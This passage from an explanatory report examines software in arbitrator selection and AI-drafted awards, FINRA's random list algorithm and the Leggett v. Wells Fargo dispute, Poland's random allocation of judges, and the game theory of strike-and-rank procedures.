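# Algorithms in the Choice of Arbitrators and Human Oversight of Automated Adjudication

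## Arbitration, appointment and the tasks that can be automated

In arbitration, two parties agree that a private arbitrator, rather than a court, will decide their dispute and that the arbitrator's decision, called the award, will bind them. Companies put arbitration clauses in many kinds of contracts, especially cross-border ones, where neither side wants to litigate in the other's home courts. Lawyers and arbitrators have used software for paperwork for decades. Some now also use it to choose the arbitrator, and a few institutions use it to write the first draft of the award.

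### From the clause to the money

In an invented but ordinary case, a Danish manufacturer sells refrigeration units to a food distributor in Brazil for €600,000. The distributor withholds the last €200,000 because the units keep failing in hot weather. Their contract provides for one arbitrator, a seat in Singapore, and an institution to run the proceedings. An institution, such as the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR), supplies rules, handles filings and fees, and often appoints the arbitrator. The seat is the place whose law governs the procedure and whose courts can annul the award, even if the hearing takes place elsewhere or online.

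The clause has effects before any arbitrator is appointed. If the distributor sues in Brazil, the manufacturer can ask the court to send the case to arbitration, and the court must do so unless it finds the clause void, inoperative or incapable of being performed. This duty comes from the New York Convention (*1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, Centre for International Law). The treaty has 172 member states, according to the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA, 2024), which writes a handbook on it for judges.

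The next steps depend on the law of the seat. Singapore and many other places base their statutes on a United Nations template, UNCITRAL's *Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration*. Under the template, anyone approached as a possible arbitrator must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality or independence, and a party can challenge the arbitrator over such doubts. Each side then submits its case and evidence, and the arbitrator holds a hearing if a party asks for one, unless both have agreed not to have one. The award must be in writing, signed by the arbitrator, and must state the date, the seat and, unless the parties waive them, the reasons.

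Suppose the arbitrator orders the distributor to pay €150,000. Most losing parties simply pay. If this one does not, two courts may come into the story. The distributor has three months to ask a court in Singapore for annulment, which lawyers also call setting aside or, in the United States, vacatur. The manufacturer can take the award to Brazil, where the distributor keeps its assets, and ask a court there to enforce it under the Convention. The Brazilian court may refuse only on one of seven grounds:

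1. a party lacked the legal capacity to agree to arbitration, or the agreement was invalid;
2. the losing party had no proper notice or could not present its case;
3. the award deals with matters outside the agreement to arbitrate;
4. the make-up of the tribunal (the arbitrator or panel) or its procedure departed from what the parties agreed or, if they agreed nothing, from the law of the seat;
5. the award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it;
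6. the law of the enforcing country does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute;
7. enforcement would offend that country's public policy.

The losing party has to prove any of the first five grounds it relies on. The court can raise the last two itself. The model law's grounds for annulment are nearly the same, but they leave out the fifth, which would make no sense at that stage.

An arbitrator's mistake is not one of the grounds on which a court can refuse to enforce an award under the New York Convention. ICCA tells judges that they may not substitute their own view of the merits for the arbitrator's, even where the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. Courts refused enforcement on Convention grounds in only about a tenth of the decisions reported in ICCA's yearbook over forty-five years. That figure leaves out the many awards that nobody resisted.

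American courts apply a different statute but reach much the same result. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024), lets a court vacate an award for corruption or fraud in obtaining it, for evident partiality, for misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. Otherwise, as FindLaw summarises the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Hall Street v. Mattel*, a court "must" confirm the award, subject only to a narrow power to modify or correct it. In 2013 a health insurer asked the Supreme Court to undo an arbitrator's ruling that its contract allowed class arbitration, a single proceeding on behalf of many claimants. The insurer lost because showing an arbitrator's error, "even his grave error", was not enough, as the law firm Faegre Drinker reports in *Supreme Court Decides Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter*. The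 court described the possibility of such mistakes as "the price of agreeing to arbitration", in a line that JD Supra quotes from the opinion.

### Who appoints, and why it matters so much

If no court will correct the arbitrator's reading of the maintenance logs, the parties' main protection against a bad reading is their say in who is appointed. *Selecting an Arbitrator in the Age of AI* (Esnou, 2025) reports a discussion among lawyers, an institution and a data company about what they look for in an arbitrator. Competence, independence and hard work came first, but one experienced arbitrator added that a candidate's approach to valuing damages can affect the result as much as the analysis of who was at fault. In the refrigeration case, that approach could easily affect the result more than the argument about whether the units failed.

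Arbitrators are usually appointed in one of three ways. One is for the parties to choose, either by agreeing on one person or, for a panel of three, by naming one arbitrator each and leaving those two to choose the third. The model law makes this the default for panels, with a court or other authority stepping in if anyone fails to make their choice within thirty days. A party is generally understood to want a sympathetic arbitrator rather than the most detached one available. Esnou's panellists said openly that they wanted someone sensitive to the merits of their side and able to argue for those merits in deliberations. Any balance comes from the opponent doing the same and from the third arbitrator.

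The second way is to leave the appointment to an institution. *A Human in the Loop* (Heep, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose Court (an administrative body, despite the name) appoints when the parties cannot agree. AAA-ICDR uses the third way, a list. It selects candidates from its roster with the parties' wishes in mind, sends out their résumés, checks for conflicts and appoints according to the parties' rankings. If the rules also let each side delete names before ranking the rest, the procedure is called strike and rank.

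Software enters each method of appointment at a different point. A party appointing its own arbitrator may buy a research tool that the other side has never seen. An institution may automate its staff's search for candidates. When the parties choose from a list, compiling it is the important step, because they can only strike and rank the names on it.

The appointment is also one of the few steps that a court will examine afterwards. An award stands even if the arbitrator misread a warranty clause, but the losing side can challenge it on the fourth ground listed above if the institution appointed the arbitrator by a method the parties had not agreed to.

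### The ladder of tasks

Heep and colleagues sort the uses of AI in arbitration into three categories: support, selection of arbitrators, and decision. A finer division is more useful because the law can treat uses within the same category differently.

| Task | What the software produces | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking conflicts of interest | Known links between a candidate and the parties | Judge whether a link matters |
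| Drawing names by lot | A random selection from a filtered roster | Set the filters, strike and rank |
| Ranking candidates | A list in order of fit | Choose from it |
| Making the appointment | One named arbitrator | Object or challenge |
| Summarising a case | Issues, arguments, a chronology | Check the summary and decide |
| Drafting an award | Reasons and a proposed result | Review, revise and sign |
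| Deciding alone | A binding decision | Agree beforehand to accept it |

The table lists tasks in the order they arise in a case, which only loosely matches their degree of risk. For example, the appointment of an arbitrator by software has legal effect, unlike the automated summary of pleadings in the next row.

Software already exists for most of these tasks. According to Esnou, the ICDR's internal system runs conflict checks, scans résumés for expertise and tracks how busy each arbitrator is. The data company Jus Mundi sells a directory that includes a conflict checker. Drawing by lot is older and simpler. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which runs the main forum for disputes between American investors and their brokers, uses a random algorithm to generate its lists of arbitrators.

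The evidence on ranking is patchier. In 2024, AAA-ICDR announced a beta version of AAAi Panelist Search, a generative-AI tool for finding candidates on its roster. Jus Mundi's recommendation tool was still in development at the end of 2025, partly because of unresolved ethical questions about how to weigh the data. *AI for legal professionals*, by the law firm Hausfeld, says that the ICC and the Singapore International Arbitration Centre have begun piloting platforms that match arbitrators to cases. It cites no source, so the claim needs confirmation.

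It is unclear whether software already appoints arbitrators. AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator drafts awards for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. According to a Mondaq article, *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the system itself picks that human from the roster, and picks another if a party objects. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the parties confirming a conflict checklist, after which an arbitrator "is then assigned". *Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, also puts the assignment after an automated conflict check but does not identify who or what makes it. If the Mondaq account is right, software now chooses the arbitrator rather than only helping with the choice.

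The AI Arbitrator already produces summaries and draft awards for construction disputes that the parties are willing to have decided on documents alone. In Canada, ADR Chambers, a private provider of arbitration and mediation, launched a similar service for small claims in August 2026. The American Arbitration Association (2026) also offers the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to a single party as a "Resolution Simulator", which gives a non-binding simulated decision. The reasoning can lead to an award only where both parties have agreed to arbitrate and an arbitrator has signed the award.

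The remaining task is the decision itself. In February 2025 the start-up Fortuna Arbitration launched Arbitrus.ai, which it presents as a full replacement for the human arbitrator. The company promises decisions within 72 hours at a cost of $10,000, compared with an average of $100,000, according to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge the Future of Dispute Resolution* (2025). A product listing on Legaltech Hub says the parties upload evidence, file briefs, cross-examine witnesses if necessary, and receive a binding decision, all in as little as seven days. Both sources describe a service on offer, which is weaker evidence than a decided case and much weaker than an award that has survived a court challenge. If such services catch on, the parties will still face the problem of appointment, because they will have to agree on a model instead of a person. Wolters Kluwer's *The New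 Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* makes this point about any dispute handed to a language model.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every system on the ladder. The first is whether the result is legally valid, meaning that a court at the seat would let the award stand and a court elsewhere would enforce it. When software helps appoint arbitrators, validity depends largely on what the parties agreed to. It also depends on whether each side was heard by the tribunal it was promised if the software helps decide the case.

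Another test is neutrality between the parties. A system fails it by favouring claimants or respondents, or a company that has fifty cases a year and knows the roster well. This test is narrower than fairness in general. Heep and colleagues warn that a tool trained on past appointments, which went disproportionately to senior Western men, may keep recommending similar people. That is a serious concern, but such a tool could still treat both parties in a case alike.

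A party also needs to be able to find out why it got a particular arbitrator or result, and to challenge it in time. Under the model law, a party that knows of a breach of the agreed procedure and continues without promptly objecting loses the right to object. An explanation that arrives with the award may come too late for the party to have the problem corrected.

Last, each system should have an identifiable person who is responsible for the outcome. Human arbitrators have duties of disclosure, and parties can challenge them. The ICDR collects feedback after each case and may suspend an arbitrator from its roster after sustained bad reviews. These checks are hard to apply to a program.

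None of the four concerns whether the award is correct, and courts mostly do not review that either. This is a reason to measure the accuracy of these systems separately rather than infer it from whether their awards survive in court.

### Assistance and delegation

Arbitrators can get help with a decision and still make it themselves, but the parties have not agreed to let them delegate it to someone or something else. Hausfeld expresses the usual professional view that AI may help to process the material but that the tribunal remains responsible for reasoning and judgment.

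In some cases, software is clearly assisting the arbitrator. The arbitrator in the refrigeration dispute has four thousand pages of maintenance logs and uses software to build a chronology of the breakdowns. She checks the entries that matter against the logs, listens to the engineers, decides that half the failures were the distributor's own fault, and writes her reasons. This would still be assistance if the software had done in a minute what once took a human assistant a week.

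The Canadian service is harder to classify. According to ADR Chambers (2026), its aiADR system identifies the issues, makes findings of fact and law, and "reaches a decision". A human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound before it goes to the parties. On this description the system decides the case and a person checks the result, although one could still call this assistance because nothing takes effect without that person's approval. The company's announcement leaves open whether the reviewer reads the evidence, and whether a reviewer who disagrees may substitute another result or only withhold the award. It is hard to see how a reviewer who reads only the draft has decided the case.

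A formal power to change the draft does not guarantee effective human oversight either. The human who signs the AI Arbitrator's awards may edit or rewrite any part of them, but according to the Mondaq article, the association had published no firm guidance on how closely that person must review the submissions. In Mealey's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er writes that the human's job shifts from deciding afresh to assessing reasoning that a machine has produced. He expects losing parties to challenge such awards as improper delegation. A Canadian court has already set aside one award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance in an award that contains no invented citations.

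## How a random list algorithm appoints arbitrators

FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also runs an arbitration forum. The random draw behind its lists of candidate arbitrators is unusually well documented because in 2022 a Georgia judge annulled an award after finding that a brokerage firm and its lawyer had manipulated the list.

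### From the roster to the panel

Suppose an investor in Atlanta claims $400,000 from a brokerage firm. According to FINRA's *How Parties Select Arbitrators*, one arbitrator decides claims of up to $100,000 and three decide larger ones, so this investor will get a panel. The candidates come from a roster that had about 8,300 people in 2022, according to *The Report of the Independent Review of FINRA’s Dispute Resolution Services* (Gerold, 2022), which a law firm prepared for FINRA's audit committee.

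The software first narrows the roster to available arbitrators with FINRA's approval, excluding anyone with a recorded conflict, such as a job or a securities account with the firm in the case. It also sorts arbitrators into two groups. Non-public arbitrators work in the financial industry or used to. Public arbitrators have no such ties, either themselves or through close family and co-workers. The chair must be a public arbitrator with extra training. Under FINRA's *12400. List Selection Algorithm and Arbitrator Rosters*, a lawyer must also have served on one case with a hearing through to the award, and anyone else on three.

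The software next searches by location, in up to three passes. It first looks for local arbitrators, meaning those whose nearest hearing location is Atlanta or who live within 75 miles of it. If there are too few, it adds people from elsewhere who have agreed to travel at FINRA's expense. In what FINRA calls extremely rare cases, staff designate further locations. Gerold found that the program still ran four passes. FINRA had stopped asking arbitrators whether they would pay for their own travel, but instead of rewriting the code, it deleted the answers from their profiles, so one pass always found no one.

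A pool has "too few" arbitrators when it contains fewer than twice as many names as the list. For example, a list of ten drawn from a pool of ten would include every arbitrator, so the selection would not be random.

| List | Smallest pool allowed | Names drawn | Names each party may strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, qualified to chair | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Public | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Non-public | 20 | 10 | 10 |

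The software then draws the names at random. In the smallest pool, each arbitrator has a 50% chance of appearing on a given list. In a city with many arbitrators, the chance is much lower, but it should be the same for everyone in the pool.

Before the parties see the list, FINRA's staff check it by hand for conflicts that the software cannot find, such as an arbitrator who is related to a party, works at the same law firm as a party's lawyer, or is suing a party. Staff may also remove someone for a practical reason, such as having moved away. They do this early so that the parties do not rank people who would have to step down anyway.

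Each side then receives the three lists, with background on every candidate, and can strike names and rank the rest. The selection then depends on the parties' choices, so it is no longer random even if the lists were. FINRA's Director of Dispute Resolution combines the rankings and appoints the highest-ranked people who can serve. The parties may strike every non-public arbitrator, in which case the third seat goes to the next public arbitrator in the rankings. If no public arbitrator is left to appoint either, the Director appoints someone the software draws at random, whom the parties never ranked.

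A party can also challenge an arbitrator for cause. Before the first hearing session, the Director will grant the challenge if it is reasonable to infer bias or an interest in the outcome. The bias must be "definite and capable of reasonable demonstration", and the Director resolves close questions on a customer's challenge in the customer's favor. Unlike a strike, a successful challenge does not count against the number of strikes a party is allowed.

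### Leggett v. Wells Fargo

In April 2017 Brian Leggett and a company called Bryson Holdings claimed more than $1 million in investment losses from Wells Fargo. FINRA's software drew the lists of arbitrators. Staff removed two who had accounts with Wells Fargo, did not tell the parties, and sent out 35 names.

One of the 35 was Fred Pinckney. Six years earlier Pinckney had sat on a panel that ordered another firm, Merrill Lynch, to pay about $520,000 to a couple named Postell. Merrill Lynch's lawyer in that case, Terry Weiss, accused all three arbitrators of bias during the hearing and demanded that they step down. FINRA took the three off its roster in 2011. It put them back a year later, after Bloomberg published a critical article and senior managers listened to the recordings. A federal court refused to annul the Postell award.

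Weiss now represented Wells Fargo. He could have struck Pinckney, but he asked the Director to remove him for bias. When the investors objected, Weiss replied that FINRA had made clear to him that "none of the Postell arbitrators would have the opportunity to serve" in his cases. The investors asked FINRA whether it had a secret agreement with Weiss. FINRA removed Pinckney the next day. It took five weeks to reply that it had no such agreement.

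The two sides then ranked the remaining names, placing Kenneth Canfield first and third, Robert Lestina third and second, and Scott Schweber second and sixth. FINRA appointed all three. After the rankings went in, Canfield's law firm sued Wells Fargo, and by September FINRA had granted Weiss's request to remove him. The software drew three new names, each side struck one, and the remaining man joined the panel. In August 2019 the panel rejected the claim and ordered Leggett to pay $51,000 of Wells Fargo's costs.

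In January 2022 Judge Belinda Edwards of Fulton County Superior Court annulled the award on five grounds. The first was the selection of the arbitrators, and the other four concerned the conduct of the hearing, the evidence and the costs. In her *Order Granting Motion to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2022), she found that FINRA removed at least three arbitrators, the Postell panel, from the lists in every case Weiss handled, without telling anyone. She thought Pinckney had reached the Leggett list only by accident. The contract promised the investors a neutral, computer-generated list, and in her view a lawyer who could "secretly red line the neutral list" had deprived them of it.

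In Leggett's case, Weiss got one name removed from the list and one arbitrator removed from the panel. Her finding about three arbitrators concerned all of Weiss's cases, and she inferred it mostly from his letter.

FINRA's audit committee hired the law firm Lowenstein Sandler to investigate. Christopher Gerold, a former head of New Jersey's securities regulator, led the review. After 29 interviews and a search of more than 150,000 documents, he concluded there had been no agreement. Some of his evidence is weak. FINRA's managers denied an agreement, but they would have done so whether or not one existed. Weiss dated the conversation behind his letter to July 2012, but FINRA's telephone records went back only to September 2014, and Weiss said he could not remember whom he had spoken to.

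The removal log is better evidence. The software requires staff to enter a reason before taking a name off a list, and Gerold found no sign that they had quietly removed a Postell arbitrator in any of Weiss's 42 cases since 2010. However, the log covers only names that have already reached a list, so it would not show that someone had kept a name out of the draw. The strongest point against a standing ban is that two of the three did reach Weiss's lists after 2012, Daniel Kolber in 2016 and Pinckney in 2017. Neither decided the case, but the other side knew about both names and had a chance to respond.

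The Georgia Court of Appeals reversed the annulment 3–0 in August 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo wins appeal of controversial court decision* (2022). "Nothing indicates that Wells Fargo manipulated the arbitrator pool", the court wrote, as quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Wins Appeal in FINRA Arb Case* (2022). Wells Fargo had made a request, the investors had answered it, and the Director had decided. The investors also argued that the Director could remove people only from an appointed panel, but the court disagreed because FINRA's rules also use "arbitrator" for people on the lists.

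FINRA says the ruling found no evidence of an agreement. The longer extracts in BrokeAndBroker's *Georgia Court of Appeals Reverses Leggett v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a post by a critic of FINRA, show a narrower holding. The judges saw no evidence that an agreement was applied in this case, since Pinckney's name was on the list, and added that even if one existed, the investors had not shown that it affected them. *Ga. Justices Won't Review Wells Fargo's FINRA Arbitral Award* (Lyskawa, 2023) reports that the Georgia Supreme Court declined to hear the investors' appeal in April 2023, which left the award in force.

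Nobody in this litigation proved, or seriously tried to prove, that the random draw favoured anyone. The dispute was over what people did to the list afterwards. Financial Planning's *FINRA ‘secret agreement’ probe ignores larger arbitration concerns* fairly points out that the review cleared FINRA of a secret deal by establishing that FINRA had openly done what the lawyer asked.

Gerold's less publicised findings about the manual steps are more useful for anyone designing such a system. Under FINRA's internal manual, staff had to remove any "account holder" with a party. Staff in the Southeast took this to include ordinary bank accounts, while other regions counted only securities accounts, so the same person could pass the check in one city and fail in another. Regional directors sent senior management a quarterly report on removals until 2015, when senior management told them to stop.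 Many directors stopped reading the removal notes as well. The log could also be misleading, as in Pinckney's case. FINRA cancelled and reissued the list when it removed him, so his entry looks like a removal from before the parties had seen any names.

FINRA accepted all of Gerold's recommendations and went further on one, giving written reasons for every decision on a challenge rather than only when a party asks. It also adopted a code of neutrality for staff and mandatory training. Gerold wanted Rule 12400 to disclose the manual conflict check, and FINRA lists that recommendation as complete, with SEC approval in September 2023. However, the rule's text on FINRA's website still describes only the random draw and the rosters, although FINRA's guide for parties explains the check in detail.

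### What a hundred draws can show

Another recommendation was to have outsiders test the software, which nobody had done since the accounting firm Ernst & Young in 2006. FINRA hired KPMG. KPMG's *Report on the FINRA Arbitrator List Selection Process and Technology* (2023) covers four attributes:

1. everyone in a pool is an approved and available arbitrator with no conflict that the system can detect;
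2. the filters follow FINRA's rules for each type of case;
3. every arbitrator in a pool has the same chance of appearing on a list;
4. the software combines the parties' strikes and rankings correctly.

To test the first and third, KPMG generated the lists for one type of case 100 times. It also set up ten types of case to check the filters and entered sample rankings to check the final step. It noted no exceptions on any of the four and saw "no discernible patterns" in the names.

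KPMG's findings are weaker evidence than they sound. FINRA defined the scope of the work, and KPMG did not verify the information FINRA gave it. KPMG states that the work was not intended to be an audit. It also discloses that one of its subsidiaries is a FINRA member and could be a party to disputes there. None of the four attributes concerns manual removals, the part of the process that had caused the trouble. KPMG also does not give the size of the pools, how often each name was drawn, or what statistical test, if any, it used to look for patterns in the draw.

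An invented example, not based on KPMG's data, shows roughly what 100 draws can detect. If the software draws 10 names from a pool of 20, each arbitrator should appear in about 50 of 100 fair draws. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that number, is the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5, so counts from 41 to 59 are unremarkable.

A fault in the program that gives one arbitrator a 55% chance would usually go unnoticed. That person should appear about 55 times, which looks normal, and would reach 60 less than one time in five. Even a count of 60 is not a reliable sign of a fault, because in a fair draw about one of 20 arbitrators will land at least 10 away from 50 by luck.

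The remedy is easy, since a computer can repeat the draw many times. Over 10,000 draws, an arbitrator with a 50% chance of being selected has an expected count of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. An arbitrator with a 55% chance would appear about 5,500 times, ten standard deviations above that expected count.

Comparing groups also helps to detect bias. Suppose ten of the 20 arbitrators have a record of ruling for investors, and the software gives each of them a 45% chance of being drawn and each of the others 55%. Over 100 draws, no single arbitrator's count might stand out. But the ten together would appear about 450 times, compared with about 500 in a fair draw, and since the standard deviation of that total is about 11.5, the shortfall would be easy to detect. KPMG reports no such comparison. A single favoured arbitrator would appear on only a few more lists, and the other side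 could strike them, so a biased draw would probably have to favour or disfavour a whole group to help one side.

### Poland's lottery for judges

Poland has had a longer argument over a similar system that assigns judges to court cases. Polish courts used to allocate cases to judges in order of arrival. For the most serious criminal charges, the prosecutor or the defence could ask for a draw and had the right to watch it, according to Sieć Obywatelska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. In January 2018 the Ministry of Justice began using a computer program instead, the System of Random Allocation of Cases (SLPS), which nobody outside the ministry could inspect.

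Two campaign groups tried, with different requests. Sieć Obywatelska asked for the source code. A Warsaw administrative court refused in December 2018, reasoning that code is a technical tool with no message about public affairs, that copyright protects it, and that disclosure might help outsiders interfere with the draw. The court thought professional bodies such as the Supreme Audit Office should check such tools. That office did audit SLPS and criticised it harshly. Mazur's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* recounts its finding that, up to the end of the audit, unfinished and missing functions had prevented the project from achieving random and even allocation.

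The other group asked for the algorithm, meaning a step-by-step description of how the program picks a judge, and won after four years. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held in 2021 that the description was public information because the steps decide who hears a citizen's case, whether or not a computer carries them out. It did not decide whether the source code was also public information. The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams, according to Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021).

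Jan Żankowski, an engineer who read the document for the foundation, thought it was good enough for a programmer to write a working copy. But he pointed out that even the full source code would not prove that the ministry's computer was running that code, or that nobody had repeated a draw until it produced the judge they wanted. To rule out both, the ministry would also have to publish the inputs, such as the list of judges and their workload settings, and take its random numbers from a source it does not control, such as the national lottery. He was also troubled by a slider labelled "Exclude from the draw", and wanted to know who operated it and under what rules.

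The dispute has since reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Rowicz*, a panel of court officials took cases away from one judge, allegedly without legal grounds, and SLPS drew a replacement. The Warsaw court that referred the case asked, among other things, whether a judge selected by a secret program can be part of a lawful tribunal. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, proposed in March 2026 that random allocation is acceptable if there are safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. In his opinion, EU law forbids legislation that lets officials withdraw a judge's cases without set criteria or stated reasons. The Court had not yet ruled as of November 2026. If it follows him, it will fault what people did around the draw, as the Leggett investors did.

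The Polish government has reduced the role of chance. Under a change that the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, described in October 2025, the system draws only the lead judge of a three-judge panel, and the head of the department chooses the other two under a set procedure. Żurek argued that drawing whole panels had left judges running between hearings and slowed cases down (300Polityka, 2025). The official who launched SLPS under the previous government objects in Brussels Signal's *In Tusk's Poland, justice isn't blind* (2025) that court presidents can now hand-pick panels for political cases. This attack is partisan, and fully random panels do cause inconvenience, but any court or institution that relaxes the draw for practical reasons gives someone a choice that others may later question.

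### What an auditable draw needs

A party who distrusts the list first needs to know the rules. FINRA does well here because it publishes its pool sizes, its passes and a monthly count of the available arbitrators in each hearing location, so an investor in Atlanta can roughly work out any candidate's chance of appearing. But the rules for the manual check have to be just as definite, and the term "account holder" was not definite enough.

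The second requirement is a log of every manual change that records who made it and when. The log should begin before the draw, because marking an arbitrator as unavailable excludes that person just as deleting the name later would. Someone also has to read the log, and many of FINRA's regional directors had stopped doing so.

The reasons for removing an arbitrator are most useful when the parties can see them. InvestmentNews' *Law firm hired by Finra bats down criticism of its selection of arbitrators* quotes the lawyer Adam Gana asking for complete transparency about "how and why arbitrators are removed". FINRA's staff now record the specific reason for each removal over a conflict, but FINRA's guide does not guarantee the parties a copy. Arbitrators may not want strangers to learn where they bank, but a short category, such as "account with a party", would protect most of their privacy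 and still let the parties object before the panel starts work.

Finally, outsiders should be able to repeat the draw. Most programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed with the same pool always produces the same list. An institution could fix the pool, take the seed from a public source such as the next lottery result, and store both. An auditor could then rerun the draw in any real case and compare the result with the list the parties received. This would be a stronger test than a hundred trial runs on an invented case. Every difference would need an entry in the log. In Leggett, a rerun would have shown within minutes whether staff had made any changes besides those involving the two arbitrators with Wells Fargo accounts. An auditor could also have used the stored pool to answer the investors' question about the other Postell arbitrators, at least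 for Kolber, who never appeared on Wells Fargo lists because he had disclosed a conflict with the firm.

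## What striking and ranking do to a neutral list

A random draw gives every arbitrator in the pool the same chance of appearing on a list, but not the same chance of serving, because the parties then strike names and rank the rest. If both sides know the candidates well, their tactical strikes and rankings can produce an arbitrator neither of them wants. If only one side knows them, the panel will tend to favour that side, even though the list was random.

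### How parties can game the rule

In the procedure economists call veto-rank, an institution sends both parties a list of n candidates, where n is odd. Without seeing the other's choices, each party strikes (n − 1)/2 names and ranks the remaining (n + 1)/2, giving its favourite a 1. The institution adds up the two ranks of each candidate whom neither party struck and appoints the one with the lowest sum, breaking ties by lot. The parties can strike at most n − 1 names between them, so at least one candidate remains. FINRA uses a similar procedure for its public lists but allows slightly fewer strikes.

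Suppose the institution in the refrigeration case sends out five names. The manufacturer prefers them in the order a, b, c, d, e, and the distributor in the order d, c, b, a, e. If each party honestly strikes its two least favourite names, the manufacturer strikes d and e, and the distributor strikes a and e. That leaves b and c. The manufacturer ranked b second and c third, and the distributor did the reverse. Each candidate's ranks add up to 5, so the institution draws lots.

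The manufacturer can do better than that. It expects the distributor to strike e, so it doesn't need to strike e itself. If it strikes c and d instead, only b is left. But the distributor can reason the same way and strike a and b, hoping to get c. If both do this, only e is left.

| | Distributor strikes a and e (honest) | Distributor strikes a and b |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer strikes d and e (honest)** | b or c, by lot | c |
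| **Manufacturer strikes c and d** | b | e |

When one party is honest and the other is not, neither can get a better result by changing only its own choice, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. The table has two, one ending in b and one in c, and each party prefers a different one. If each party makes the choice that belongs to the equilibrium it prefers, the result is e.

De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, show with another example that even an equilibrium can select an arbitrator whom both parties like less than someone else on the list. One party ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e and the other ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Each strikes b and the other's favourite, so c is chosen, although both prefer b. Neither party can keep b on the list by changing its own strikes, because the other has also struck b.

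The three economists judge a procedure by two tests. No other candidate should suit both parties better than the one appointed, and each party should get someone no worse than the middle name in its own ranking. Veto-rank passes both tests if everyone is honest. But de Clippel and colleagues prove that when parties act strategically, no procedure in which they submit their choices simultaneously can pass both tests for all preferences, even if it draws lots. Part of the proof uses an older theorem by Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, which implies that a simultaneous procedure whose equilibria always pass the first test must let one party dictate the result. The dictator's favourite may be the other party's last choice.

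Another proposition shows that no procedure in which the parties take turns, however many turns there are, can ensure that strategic parties always reach a result that honest veto-rank would have produced. These proofs assume that each party knows the other's preferences. That is plausible for a union and an employer who have argued before the same arbitrators for years, but less so for strangers.

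### Shortlisting

Taking turns can still satisfy the two tests, even if it cannot reproduce honest veto-rank. In the procedure that de Clippel and colleagues call shortlisting, one party picks (n + 1)/2 of the n names and the other appoints the arbitrator from those.

If the manufacturer goes first in the refrigeration case, it chooses its favourite, b, from the distributor's top three candidates, d, c and b. It shortlists b with the distributor's two least favourite, a and e, and the distributor picks b. If the distributor goes first, it shortlists c, d and e, and the manufacturer picks c. Neither order leads to e, but going first is an advantage, so a coin toss should decide who does. No other outcome rule passes both tests with only two moves, whichever party starts.

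To compare the procedures, the economists recruited 158 undergraduates at New York University. Seventy used veto-rank and 88 used shortlisting, and every round had five options worth between $0 and $1. Each student played 40 rounds against changing opponents, ten for each of four pairs of preferences. A result counts as bad in this table if it failed either test.

| The two players' preferences | Honest play under veto-rank | Bad results, veto-rank | Bad results, shortlisting |
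|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the best two options | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the best three, with the same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Mixed, with one player's favourite the other's last choice | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Many of the dishonest players were clearly thinking ahead. In the second row, for example, 69% of them chose a best reply to an honest opponent. Practice helped when preferences were completely opposed, a case in which honesty is an equilibrium. Bad results there fell from 41% among students who met the case early to 11% among those who met it late. In the other three cases, veto-rank did no better with experienced players.

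Shortlisting had fewer bad results in every row, but the difference in the third was not statistically significant. Shortlisting did less well there because the player who went first often left an available compromise off the shortlist, and some resentful opponents retaliated by picking an option that was worse for both. A lawyer spending a client's money would probably be less tempted to retaliate. The gains were also small, at most about five cents a round on combined earnings of around $1.70.

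Real cases also provide some evidence of strategic ranking. New Jersey's public employment commission used veto-rank between 1985 and 1996. The economists found 249 instances in which an employer saw the same two arbitrators on two lists and neither had been appointed in the meantime. In about a third of them, the employer reversed its order of preference. These reversals are consistent with strategic ranking, although an employer might also want a different arbitrator for a different dispute.

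Barberà and Coelho (2022), in *Compromising on compromise rules*, propose versions of shortlisting in which the parties decide who draws up the list and how long it is. In an experiment reported in *Fairness vs. Simplicity in Appointment Rules* (Alós-Ferrera, Barberà and colleagues, 2025), procedures did poorly if their equilibria were unfair to one side, and people strayed from equilibrium when a procedure had many steps.

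*Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing a panel by having one party sort the names into groups and the other pick one from each. To pick three arbitrators from 15, the first party would make one group of three and two groups of five, leaving two names out. If the parties' interests are opposed and both know how every candidate leans, the panel will be the third, eighth and thirteenth names in order of friendliness to one side. The paper proves that no other three names represent the whole list as well. For a single arbitrator, the method is the same as shortlisting and selects the middle candidate.

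All these designs need two well-informed parties. Suppose a brokerage firm and an investor with opposed interests must choose among five candidates, and the investor cannot tell the candidates apart. If both parties were informed, they would end up with the firm's third choice. If the investor instead makes a shortlist of three at random, the firm picks its favourite of them, which on average falls halfway between its first and second choices. If the firm makes the shortlist, it offers its three favourites and on average gets its second choice. Veto-rank would be about as bad for the investor.

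### When only one side knows the names

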